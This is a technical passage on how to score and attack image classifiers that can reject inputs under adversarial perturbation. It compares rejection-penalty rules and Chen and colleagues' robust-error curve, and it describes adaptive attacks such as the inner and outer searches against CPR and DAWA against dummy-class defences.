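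Averaged over clean and attacked images and all four variations, IKL-AT is more accurate than standard adversarial training (69.90% against 68.05%) but has a slightly worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85). EV-AT is best on both, with an accuracy of 71.84% and an AUGRC of 6.52.

The rankings look surprisingly good under attack. Standard adversarial training has an $A$ of 97.49% on attacked images and only 86.78% on clean ones, probably because of how the attack works. AutoAttack is designed to change the label, not to make the classifier confident in the wrong one, so many successful attacks probably land just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low. When it fails, it returns the clean image by default. Both effects would make errors easier to distinguish from correct answers.

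Another result in the paper supports this explanation. Sournac and colleagues also ran PGD with 100 steps, which keeps increasing the classifier's loss after the label has changed. PGD lowers accuracy less than AutoAttack does, at least against IKL-AT and EV-AT. But in tests with two of the four variations of the training pictures, all seven methods had a worse AUGRC under PGD. With one of these variations, the AUGRC of standard adversarial training was 12.20 under AutoAttack and 15.54 under PGD.

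EV-AT's lead also shrank in that test, which used the same confidence score for every method. Its AUGRC was 0.75 better than TRADES-AWP's under AutoAttack but only 0.27 better under PGD. In another variant, the lead fell from 2.27 to 0.12, and a lead of 0.12 is far smaller than the differences between training runs of TRADES-AWP. The switch to a shared score may explain part of the change. None of the benchmark's attacks targets the rejection score, so an adaptive attack could well change the order again.

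The AUGRC under attack also cannot replace a result at a threshold fixed on clean images. It measures coverage as a share of the attacked inputs, and a threshold that keeps 99% of correctly classified clean images might accept most attacked inputs or hardly any. Sournac and colleagues report that, for three of the existing methods, limiting the risk under AutoAttack to 5% would require accepting only 18% to 26% of the attacked images. They do not report how many clean images the same thresholds would reject.

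## Scoring rejected attacked inputs

In the log of 1,000 images, the defence has a robust accuracy of 45.0% and a robust accuracy with detection of 65.0%. The gap comes from the 200 images that it labelled correctly when clean and rejected after the attack, so it depends only on how heavily the evaluator penalises the rejection of an attacked input. Researchers have penalised it as heavily as a wrong label, not at all, and by various amounts in between.

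### Two opposite rules

The standard robust error charges the full amount, because its formula counts any output with $f(x')\neq y$ as an error and ⊥ is never equal to $y$. Tramèr defines a robust error with detection, which makes it free to reject an attacked input:

$$R^{\text{rej}}_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\},\;\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right)\right]$$

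The first term is 1 if the defence mislabels or rejects the clean input $x$. The second is 1 if any input in the ball gets a wrong label. Rejecting an input in the ball does not make the second term 1, because ⊥ is in the set $\{y,\bot\}$. The sample counts as an error if either term is 1.

Because of the first term, a defence that answers ⊥ to everything has an error of 100%. For the same reason, robust accuracy with detection can't exceed the clean accuracy with rejections counted as errors, which is 85.0% for the log.

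However, the first term guards against rejection at only one point in the ball, the original picture. A detector could accept every unaltered picture in the dataset and reject any picture that had been changed at all. If its clean accuracy were 95%, its robust accuracy with detection would also be 95%. Yet it would be useless for images from a camera, because two photographs of the same scene are never identical. Chen and colleagues object to the free rule for this reason.

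Later papers still use this rule. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023), which studies defences that use the unlabelled test inputs before labelling them, states that rejecting a perturbed input is not an error. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which detects attacks from inconsistencies between a network's layers, goes further. It scores only inputs that the classifier labels correctly when clean, and counts an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the attacked input and the detector misses the attack. All other outcomes count towards "robust accuracy".

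That measure has no term for rejected clean inputs, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%, and readers also need the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the full system scores between 93.3% and 93.6% under one of the paper's adaptive attacks. If the 5% refers to the same inputs, Tramèr's first term could subtract up to 5 points. The measure's name is a larger problem, because a reader might compare 93% with the robust accuracies on RobustBench, where the best classifiers score in the low seventies and no model can reject inputs.

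### A photo filter and a road sign

Suppose a website uses a classifier to block banned pictures, and sends any picture the classifier rejects to a human reviewer. An attacker alters a banned picture so that the classifier will label it harmless. If the classifier rejects it instead, the reviewer can still see what the picture shows, because the change is too small to hide the content. The attack fails, and the website pays for perhaps a minute of the reviewer's time. The standard rule would score this defence no better than one that published the picture. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in medical diagnosis, where a classifier handles the easy cases and leaves the difficult ones to people.

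The free rule assumes that the reviewer gets the answer right. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) attacks systems that pass inputs on to experts, and claims to be the first study to do so. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, the three simulated experts are strong on 58, 47 and 5 categories, so an input that reaches the third expert will often get a wrong answer. The paper compares the systems by their accuracy on clean and attacked inputs. If an evaluator knows who handles the rejected inputs and how often they are right, scoring the final answer this way is better than guessing a penalty for rejections.

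A car approaching a road sign is in a very different position. At 100 km/h it travels 28 metres per second, so if the driver needs five seconds to take over after a rejection, the car covers 140 metres before anyone acts on the sign. For a sign that the classifier could have read, the standard rule is therefore more accurate than the rule that doesn't penalise rejections, although it probably penalises them too heavily.

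### Attackers who want a rejection

The free rule also assumes that every attacker wants a wrong label, but some would be satisfied with a rejection. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic could put a sticker on a sign so that every passing car hands control to its driver.

The photo filter is vulnerable too. Suppose it checks 100,000 pictures a day and sends the 2% it rejects, or 2,000, to reviewers. An attacker then uploads 5,000 harmless pictures, altered so that the classifier rejects them, which leaves the reviewers with 7,000 to check. If they can check only 3,000 a day, the website has to delay the rest, block them or publish them unchecked. If it publishes them, the attacker can get a banned picture through just by making the classifier reject it. Yet the free rule counts all 5,000 rejections as successes for the defence if the classifier labels the unaltered pictures correctly.

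An evaluator who considers forced rejection a realistic threat should report how many correctly classified clean images an attacker can make the defence reject. The usual attacks don't measure this, because they are designed to cause wrong labels and cause rejections only by accident. The evaluator should also record each attack's results in a separate row, because a log that keeps only the worst outcome for each image omits some of the rejections.

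### Charging less for larger changes

The simplest compromise is a fixed penalty for rejection. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) assigns a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and $c$ for rejecting any input, attacked or clean. The loss for each sample is the largest penalty anywhere in the ball. In the log, the defence gives 315 images a wrong label either before or after the attack, and rejects another 235 at least once without ever mislabelling them. The average loss is therefore $(315+235c)/1{,}000$, or 40.9% when $c$ is 0.4.

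Kato and colleagues require $c$ to be above 0, because otherwise a model could reject everything without penalty, and below 0.5. The upper limit comes from problems with two classes and no attacker, where the likelier label is wrong at most half the time. Under attack, a label can be wrong much more than half the time, so rejecting can make sense even when $c$ is above 0.5.

With a fixed penalty, rejecting a barely changed picture counts the same as rejecting one altered by the whole budget. Chen and colleagues argue that rejecting the barely changed picture should carry a larger penalty. A good classifier can usually label such a picture correctly, so rejecting it loses a correct answer. Near the limit of the budget, correct labelling may be impossible, and rejecting is then the best option. Small changes also occur without an attacker, for example from camera noise.

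They therefore define a rejection loss $\ell(r)$, which is the charge for rejecting an input at distance $r$ from the clean one. It lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as $r$ grows. They use two forms:

$$\ell_{\text{step}}(r)=\mathbf{1}\{r\le\alpha_0\varepsilon\}\qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(r)=\left(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{t}$$

The step form charges the full price up to a chosen fraction $\alpha_0$ of the budget and nothing beyond it. The ramp form falls gradually from 1 to 0, and a larger $t$ makes it fall sooner. For a budget of 8/255, the charges are:

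| Size of the rejected change | Step, $\alpha_0=0.25$ | Ramp, $t=1$ | Ramp, $t=2$ | Ramp, $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean input) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/255 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total robust loss is the worst charge that an attacker can cause, averaged over samples:

$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} q(x')\right],\qquad q(x')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x') \text{ is a wrong label}\\ \ell(d(x,x')) & \text{if } f(x')=\bot\\ 0 & \text{if } f(x')=y\end{cases}$$

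An image adds 1 to the sum if the defence mislabels any input in the ball around it. Otherwise, it adds the rejection loss for the smallest change that the defence rejects, because this loss never increases with the size of the change. For a classifier that never rejects an input, the total robust loss equals the standard robust error.

A rejection penalty that falls as the change to the input grows doesn't suit every threat. The ramp gives no penalty for a rejection that needs the whole budget, even though the driver still has to take over the car. If the attacker wants rejections and can use the full budget, a fixed penalty describes the harm better. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the right penalty may depend on the input as well as the size of the change. For instance, rejecting a stop sign is probably worse than rejecting a parking sign.

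### One curve for every price

To avoid choosing a rejection loss in advance, Chen and colleagues propose publishing a curve. Let $\alpha$ be a fraction of the budget between 0 and 1. The robust error with rejection at $\alpha$ is

$$s(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\alpha\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\},\;\max_{x'':\,d(x,x'')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x'')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right)\right]$$

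A wrong label counts as an error anywhere in the ball, but a rejection counts as an error only within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of the clean input. At $\alpha=0$, this smaller ball contains only the clean input, so $s(0)$ is the robust error with detection. At $\alpha=1$, it is the whole ball, so $s(1)$ is the standard robust error. Between the two, $s(\alpha)$ never decreases as $\alpha$ grows. If the curve is flat, rejections of attacked inputs make no difference to the score.

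A lemma in the paper turns the curve into a total robust loss for any rejection loss that never rises and goes from $\ell(0)=1$ to $\ell(\varepsilon)=0$:

$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell)=-\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,d\ell(\alpha\varepsilon)$$

To see why, start with the images that count as errors even at $\alpha=0$. The defence either gives them a wrong label somewhere in the ball or rejects them when clean, so each costs 1 and together they contribute $s(0)$. As $\alpha$ grows, the curve rises whenever it reaches the smallest change at which the defence rejects another image. That image costs $\ell(\alpha\varepsilon)$. Adding up these charges gives

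$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell)=s(0)+\int_0^1 \ell(\alpha\varepsilon)\,ds(\alpha)$$

and integration by parts turns this into the lemma. The loss is thus a weighted average of the curve, with the most weight where the charge falls fastest. The step loss falls all at once, so its total is simply $s(\alpha_0)$. The ramp gives

$$L_\varepsilon=t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\,d\alpha$$

which for $t=1$ is the area under the curve.

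The log supplies two points of such a curve, $s(0)=0.35$ and $s(1)=0.55$. Suppose that another attack, limited to half the budget, gets 50 of the 200 images rejected, so that $s(0.5)=0.40$. Straight lines join the three points. For the ramp with $t=1$, the area is

$$0.5\times\frac{0.35+0.40}{2}+0.5\times\frac{0.40+0.55}{2}=0.1875+0.2375=0.425$$

For $t=2$, it is easier to add up the charges. Over the first half of the budget, the average of $(1-\alpha)^2$ is $7/12$, and the curve rises by 0.05. Over the second half, the average is $1/12$, and the curve rises by 0.15. The loss is therefore

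$$0.35+0.05\times\tfrac{7}{12}+0.15\times\tfrac{1}{12}\approx 0.392$$

With a step loss at $\alpha_0=0.5$, the defence's loss is 0.40, which can be read directly from the curve. Its loss is between 0.35 and 0.55 for any rejection loss.

Three points are too few to determine the area exactly. Since the curve can't fall, the area is at least $0.5\times0.35+0.5\times0.40=0.375$ and at most $0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.55=0.475$. The estimate of 0.425 comes from assuming that the curve rises linearly between the points.

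### A defence that rejects almost any small change

The curve shows a weakness in CCAT, the confidence-calibrated classifier from Stutz and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean inputs, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.50%. The other four published methods in the comparison all scored 0% at this budget, which was larger than the 0.3 used in training.

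But for 99.30% of the test images, CCAT rejects at least one change of 0.02 or less. A change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 steps between black and white, which a person would hardly notice. Both results come from the same classifier, and a score reflects the second only if it penalises rejecting small changes.

Chen and colleagues compare CCAT with their own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR adds a check to an ordinary classifier, usually one with adversarial training. For each input, it uses PGD to search a small surrounding region for a point that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the input, because the decision boundary must be close. On CIFAR-10, the region has a radius of about 1.4/255 and the search takes ten steps, so each prediction needs roughly ten times the usual computation or more.

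A one-dimensional example shows how rejection can help or hurt. Suppose a clean image is $0.8\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary and the defence rejects everything within $0.25\varepsilon$ of the boundary. As an attacker pushes the image towards the boundary, the defence gives the right label up to $0.55\varepsilon$ and then rejects the image for the rest of the budget. It would accept a wrong label only beyond $1.05\varepsilon$, which is outside the budget. Without rejection, the same classifier would be wrong from $0.8\varepsilon$ onwards. With the ramp at $t=1$, the loss on this image is 0.45 with rejection and 1 without it. However, for an image $1.1\varepsilon$ from the boundary, the classifier alone is right throughout the budget, while the defence rejects changes above $0.85\varepsilon$ and has a loss of 0.15.

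The table gives the total robust losses on MNIST at a budget of 0.4 for CCAT and for CPR on top of standard adversarial training:

| Charge for a rejection | CCAT | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs only | 0.245 | 0.096 |
| Full price up to 0.004 | 0.252 | 0.096 |
| Full price up to 0.02 | 0.994 | 0.097 |
| Full price up to 0.04 | 1.000 | 0.098 |
| Ramp, $t=4$ | 0.914 | 0.116 |
| Ramp, $t=2$ | 0.955 | 0.187 |
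| Ramp, $t=1$ | 0.977 | 0.340 |

CCAT's loss rises from about a quarter to almost 1 once the full penalty applies to rejecting changes of 0.02. CPR's loss stays near 0.1 because CPR seldom rejects small changes. The ramp raises CPR's loss more because it also penalises rejecting larger changes, which CPR does.

CPR's advantage on CIFAR-10 is smaller but fairly consistent. The first two defences below reject inputs when the classifier's confidence is low, and the last two use CPR on the same kinds of classifier. The developers set every threshold so that each defence would reject about 5% of clean-correct images.

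| Defence | Clean inputs only, 8/255 | Full price up to a tenth of the budget, 8/255 | Ramp $t=1$, 8/255 | Clean inputs only, 16/255 | Ramp $t=1$, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.912 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
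| TRADES, CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.457 | 0.781 | 0.800 |

According to the paper's summary, CPR reduces the loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3%. This is a relative reduction, from 0.849 to 0.787 with the ramp at $t=2$ and the larger budget. The absolute reduction is 6.2 points.

A tenth of 8/255 is 0.8/255, less than one step of a colour value. An ordinary image file can't store such a change, so this column describes an attacker who can feed exact numbers to the classifier. That limit on attackers may not help CCAT much in practice, because in the test by Addepalli and colleagues, slight random noise alone made the same kind of classifier reject most images.

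The comparison has other limits. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment once, on a small network, and measured robustness on only 1,000 test images. Without rejection, the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below 49%, far behind today's best classifiers, so CPR may help a stronger classifier more or less than it helped this one. They also designed the adaptive attacks on their own defence, and a better attack could raise its losses.

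### When rejecting makes a defence worse

The two ends of the curve are enough for a fixed price. If rejecting a clean input costs 1 and rejecting any attacked input costs $c$, the loss is

$$L=s(0)+c\,\bigl(s(1)-s(0)\bigr)$$

Comparing this with the robust error of the same classifier without rejection gives a break-even penalty for rejection. The next table makes this comparison for CPR with TRADES, using the budgets from training. The accuracies come from Chen and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

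| Dataset | No rejection | CPR, rejections free | CPR, rejections are errors | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.3% | 95.8% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| SVHN | 52.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 57.1% | 45.9% | 0.75 |

CPR is worth using on CIFAR-10 if a rejection does less than about three-quarters of the harm of a wrong label, and on MNIST if it does less than about 7% of that harm. An attacker with the full MNIST budget can make CPR reject nearly every digit, though the classifier alone would have labelled most of them correctly. CCAT has the same problem when the attacker makes much smaller changes to the input. These thresholds are approximate because the fourth column uses the strongest single attack for causing rejections, and a combination of attacks might lower both the accuracies and the thresholds.

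This is consistent with *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025), which studies people who alter their own inputs to get a favourable decision. It shows that the option to abstain never leaves the decision-maker worse off if they use it optimally, however large the penalty for abstaining, because they can always choose never to abstain. But using it optimally requires knowing the penalty. CPR's developers set its rejection rate from clean images without assuming a particular penalty, so its users have no such guarantee.

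The ends of the curve can also show that the estimate in the middle is weak. Chen and colleagues measured ten points, but none between $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, and joined them with straight lines. CPR with TRADES has an error of 0.043 on MNIST at $\alpha=0.2$ and at least 0.996 at $\alpha=1$, so most of the rise probably happens in this gap. The published loss for the ramp with $t=1$ is 0.292, but the true area could be anywhere from about 0.06 to about 0.52, depending on where the curve rises. Chen and colleagues attribute CPR's poor results with some ramps on MNIST to its rejection of large changes. That is still plausible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, which a few more points above $\alpha=0.5$ would have resolved.

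### Who sets the price

The developer of a defence rarely knows how much harm a rejection will do. The website's operator knows how many reviewers it employs, and the car manufacturer knows how the car behaves when it can't read a sign, so they are better placed to set the penalty for a rejection. They should set it before they see the scores, since otherwise they can pick a penalty that makes their preferred defence win.

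Even an operator may choose a rejection penalty that suits only itself. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could use a model's uncertainty as an excuse to withhold decisions from people they would rather not serve, and that some groups may get more rejections than others. An operator that sets no penalty for rejections has little reason to notice this. When the inputs concern people, the penalty should reflect how much a rejection harms the person rejected, and the evaluator should report rejection rates for each group as well as the average.

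Researchers have not settled on one score for cases where nobody knows how bad a rejection is compared with a wrong label. The July 2026 benchmark from Sournac and colleagues reports accuracy under attack and the quality of the rejections as separate groups of measures. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a theoretical approach that also counts wrong labels and rejections separately. It looks for a limit on the number of rejections while allowing no wrong labels, which treats a wrong label as infinitely worse than a rejection. Separate figures avoid an arbitrary weighting, but readers can't calculate a total robust loss from them without knowing how small a change is enough to cause a rejection.

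*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for a different curve, which shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows. It considers only classifiers that always answer. Chen and colleagues' curve keeps the budget fixed and varies the range within which a rejection counts as an error. For a defence that can reject, both the budget and this range are uncertain, so its evaluator could publish the curve over $\alpha$ at two or three budgets, as Chen and colleagues do for 8/255 and 16/255.

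An evaluator who can't publish a full curve should at least give both ends, which are all a reader needs to apply a fixed penalty $c$ for each rejection. With that penalty, the loss for the log is $0.35+0.20c$. It is better to add a column to the log for the smallest change that made the defence reject each image. With the record of wrong labels, that column gives the whole curve, and anyone can then apply their own penalty without repeating the attacks. If the attack misses a smaller change that the defence would also reject, the curve is too low.

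## Attacking a defence that can reject

An attack on an ordinary classifier only has to cause a wrong label. When the defence can reject inputs, the attacker's goal has to match the score the evaluator plans to report. If a rejection counts as an error, the attacker succeeds by causing either a wrong label or a rejection. If rejecting an attacked input carries no penalty, the attacker has to cause a wrong label on an input that the defence accepts.

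Some defences treat rejection as an extra class and output whichever class has the highest score. Let $z_y$ be the score of the true label, $z_w$ the highest score of any wrong label, and $z_\bot$ the score of rejection. The attacker's goal is then:

| Rejecting an attacked input | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Counts as an error | $\max(z_w, z_\bot) > z_y$ |
| Is free | $z_w > \max(z_y, z_\bot)$ |

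Standard attacks lower the true label's score until any other output overtakes it. This is the wrong goal under the free rule, which counts rejecting an attacked input as a success for the defence. Suppose a picture of a frog starts with scores of 6 for "frog", 2 for "truck" and 3 for rejection. Rejection is the closest rival, so the attack may well end in a rejection, with scores of 3, 2 and 5. Another picture in the same ε-ball might score 3, 5 and 4, so the defence would classify it as a truck, but an attack that stops at the first rejection would not find it.

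Conversely, if rejections count as errors but the evaluator searches only for inputs that the defence accepts and mislabels, the measured robust accuracy will be too high.

### Attacking the classifier first

Many evaluators attack the classifier without its detector and then run the detector on the resulting pictures. Suppose again that a defence rejects everything within $0.25\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, but that the clean picture is now $0.6\varepsilon$ from the boundary. An attack on the classifier can stop as soon as the label changes, just beyond $0.6\varepsilon$, and the detector then rejects the result. If the attack instead continued to between $0.85\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the defence would accept the wrong label.

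This shortcut can miss rejections too. If the clean picture is $1.1\varepsilon$ from the boundary, AutoAttack can't change the classifier's label and returns the picture unaltered. The evaluator then records "correct", although a change of $0.9\varepsilon$ would cause a rejection.

Attacking only the classifier can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) re-examined a detector that checks the classifier's internal activations for signs of an attack. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 99%, but their attack targeted only the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also makes the picture's internal features resemble those of an ordinary picture, so that the detector accepts it. This attack reduced the robust accuracy to below 12%.

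### An inner and an outer search

Chen and colleagues designed a two-part attack to measure their curve of robust error, $s(\alpha)$, which counts a wrong label as an error anywhere in the ball but a rejection only within $\alpha\varepsilon$ of the clean picture. They first rewrite the curve as

$$s(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\alpha\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=\bot\},\;\max_{x'':\,d(x,x'')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x'')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right)\right]$$

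The inner search looks for a rejected input $x'$ in the small ball, and the outer search looks for an input $x''$ in the whole ball that the model accepts and misclassifies. The inner search doesn't need to look for misclassified inputs because the outer search covers them. An evaluator runs the outer search once for each picture and the inner search once for each value of $\alpha$ above 0.

The objectives depend on how the defence decides to reject. For a defence that rejects low-confidence inputs, let $h_k(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$. The inner search minimises the highest of these probabilities:

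$$x'=\arg\min_{d(x,x')\le\alpha\varepsilon}\;\max_k h_k(x')$$

The outer search takes each wrong label $j$ in turn and maximises its probability:

$$x''_j=\arg\max_{d(x,x'')\le\varepsilon}\;\log h_j(x'')$$

A high probability for a wrong label $j$ makes the classifier mislabel the input and gets the input past the confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, the search produces nine candidates, one for each wrong label, and Chen and colleagues keep the one with the highest probability for its target label. If the defence treats rejection as a separate class, the inner search raises the probability of that class, and the outer search targets only the wrong labels.

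Chen and colleagues' own defence, CPR, is harder to attack. Let $T(x)$ be the point where CPR's search for a different label near $x$ ends. CPR accepts a wrong label $j$ only if the classifier outputs $j$ at both $x''$ and $T(x'')$, so the outer search maximises the two together:

$$x''_j=\arg\max_{d(x,x'')\le\varepsilon}\;\bigl[\log h_j(x'')+\log h_j(T(x''))\bigr]$$

The attack needs the gradient of this expression to know how to change the picture. But $T$ is computed in many small steps and has no usable gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore compute $T(x'')$ exactly when they evaluate the objective, but assume that $T(x'')=x''$ when they calculate the gradient. This is reasonable on CIFAR-10, where the two points are never more than about 1.4/255 apart. The approximation is rougher on MNIST, where they can be 0.1 apart, a third of the smaller budget.

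There are three inner searches for attacking CPR. The first minimises the classifier's confidence at $x'$, which makes it easy for CPR's own search to change the label. The second minimises the confidence at both $x'$ and $T(x')$. The third looks for a class with a high probability at $x'$ and a low one at $T(x')$, so that the two labels disagree.

None of the inner searches is reliable alone. The table gives CPR's accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, with every rejection counted as an error and the strongest outer attack held fixed:

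| Inner search | CPR with standard adversarial training | CPR with TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence at $x'$ | 50.9% | 7.6% |
| Low confidence at $x'$ and $T(x')$ | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| Different labels at $x'$ and $T(x')$ | 65.8% | 0.4% |

The search for different labels is the weakest search against one version of CPR and the strongest against the other. An evaluator who used it alone would report a gap of more than 65 points between the two versions, whereas using the best search for each version gives a gap of about 12 points.

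Each search runs for 200 steps from several starting points with three step sizes. Chen and colleagues combine the runs for each picture. If any outer attack finds an accepted wrong label, the picture counts as an error at every $\alpha$. Otherwise, it counts as an error from the smallest $\alpha$ at which an inner search finds a rejection.

They also include AutoAttack among the outer attacks, which shows how well it does against CPR by itself. The next table gives the robust accuracy with detection at the budgets used in training:

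| Dataset and base classifier | AutoAttack | Wrong label at $x''$ | Wrong label at $x''$ and $T(x'')$ | All outer attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard adversarial training | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 98.1% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| SVHN, standard adversarial training | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 71.1% | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 56.7% |
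| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 61.5% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 57.1% |

Using AutoAttack alone would overstate CPR's score by 1.5 to 9.1 points. On SVHN, this nearly doubles CPR's apparent benefit. The TRADES classifier without rejection has a robust accuracy of 52.0%, and CPR seems to add 19.1 points under AutoAttack but adds only 10.0 under the full set of attacks. The misclassified inputs that AutoAttack finds probably tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where CPR rejects.

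On SVHN and CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over AutoAttack comes from optimising for a confident wrong label. Adding $T$ to the objective lowers the score by less than a point on these datasets and makes each step take many times the computation. On MNIST, the version without $T$ is weaker than AutoAttack. The combination is stronger than the best single attack in four of the six rows.

### Dummy classes

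A defence can exploit the same weakness in standard attacks without rejecting anything. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that it may be too strict to train a classifier to give an attacked picture the same label as the clean one. They ran a PGD attack against four kinds of adversarially trained classifier and found that up to 40% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures fooled all four.

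Their method, DUCAT, gives every real class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has 20 outputs. During training, a clean frog image is labelled mainly "frog" and partly "dummy frog", and an attacked one is labelled the other way round. When the classifier is in use, a short piece of code outside the network turns "dummy frog" back into "frog". Wang and colleagues describe a dummy output as a sign of a possible attack, but the user still gets a normal label, so there are no rejections to score and standard robust accuracy is the right measure.

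Adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reportedly raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Adversarial training usually improves one of these while lowering the other.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) showed that most of this robustness was an artefact of the attack. AutoAttack searches for an input that makes any other output score higher than the true label, and the dummy partner's score is usually the easiest to raise. Suppose an attacked picture of a frog scores 2 for "frog", 4 for "dummy frog" and 2.5 for "deer", the highest of the rest. AutoAttack has succeeded by its own criterion because "frog" is no longer on top, but the defence turns "dummy frog" back into "frog", so the picture counts as robust.

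With $K$ real classes, let $y+K$ be the dummy partner of the true class $y$. An attack on DUCAT really succeeds only if

$$\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i>\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})$$

This has the same form as the condition for a defence that can reject freely, with the dummy partner in place of rejection. In the example, 2.5 is less than 4, so the attack has to continue.

DAWA lowers both scores at once. It uses the cross-entropy loss, written CE, which is high when the classifier gives a low probability to the named output. The attack increases

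$$w\,\mathrm{CE}(z,\,y)+(1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}(z,\,y+K),\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

The weight $w$ shifts the effort to whichever of the two outputs has the higher score, and $c$ controls how abruptly it shifts. Setting $c$ near 2 gave Yu and colleagues their best result against one version of DUCAT. In the example, this makes $w$ about 0.02, so nearly all of the effort goes into lowering "dummy frog". As "dummy frog" falls below "frog", the effort shifts back to "frog". Yu and colleagues also rescale the scores before computing the loss, to reduce rounding errors in the gradient.

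They ran DAWA with 100 steps, and then a version with 1,000 steps that also aims at particular wrong labels. The table compares their results at 8/255 with AutoAttack, and with the same training methods without dummy classes, as measured by Wang and colleagues:

| Dataset and training method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | DUCAT, AutoAttack | DUCAT, DAWA with 100 steps | DUCAT, DAWA with 1,000 steps |
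|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

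MART and Consistency-AT are variants of adversarial training. In all six rows, DUCAT makes the classifier less robust than it was without dummy classes. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, DUCAT raises clean accuracy by about 6 points and lowers robust accuracy by about 17, so the usual trade-off between the two reappears.

The exact figures are slightly uncertain. For the defence in the top row, a chart in the DAWA paper gives 56.80%, 35.60% and 26.42%, while the table gives 58.61%, 32.01% and 29.52%. The table's AutoAttack figures are also identical to those Wang and colleagues published, which are averages over three training runs, so the attacks may not all have used the same trained network. The drop is about 30 points in both the chart and the table.

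More computation would not have fixed the original evaluation. AutoAttack used 4,900 steps, and DAWA surpassed its result after three steps. One can quickly check any defence of this kind by merging each real class with its dummy partner before the attack, taking the higher of the two scores. AutoAttack then has ten outputs and the right condition for success. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output as a unit is not enough, and found that an abrupt switch between the two scores made DAWA weaker than a gradual one did. The merged version is therefore probably not the strongest attack, but it takes only a few lines of code.

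### Success at larger budgets

Evaluators need to notice a weak attack before somebody publishes a stronger one. A simple check is to increase the budget, which can never make the defence truly more robust and in practice should make the attack succeed much more often.

Chen and colleagues' results for CCAT, the confidence-calibrated classifier, show what a warning looks like. They compared the attack that its developers had used, a version of PGD, with their own search for a confident wrong label. The table gives the robust accuracy with detection:

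| Dataset | Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Developers' PGD | 64.1% | 62.3% |
| SVHN | Confident wrong label | 45.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Developers' PGD | 43.7% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confident wrong label | 27.7% | 8.8% |

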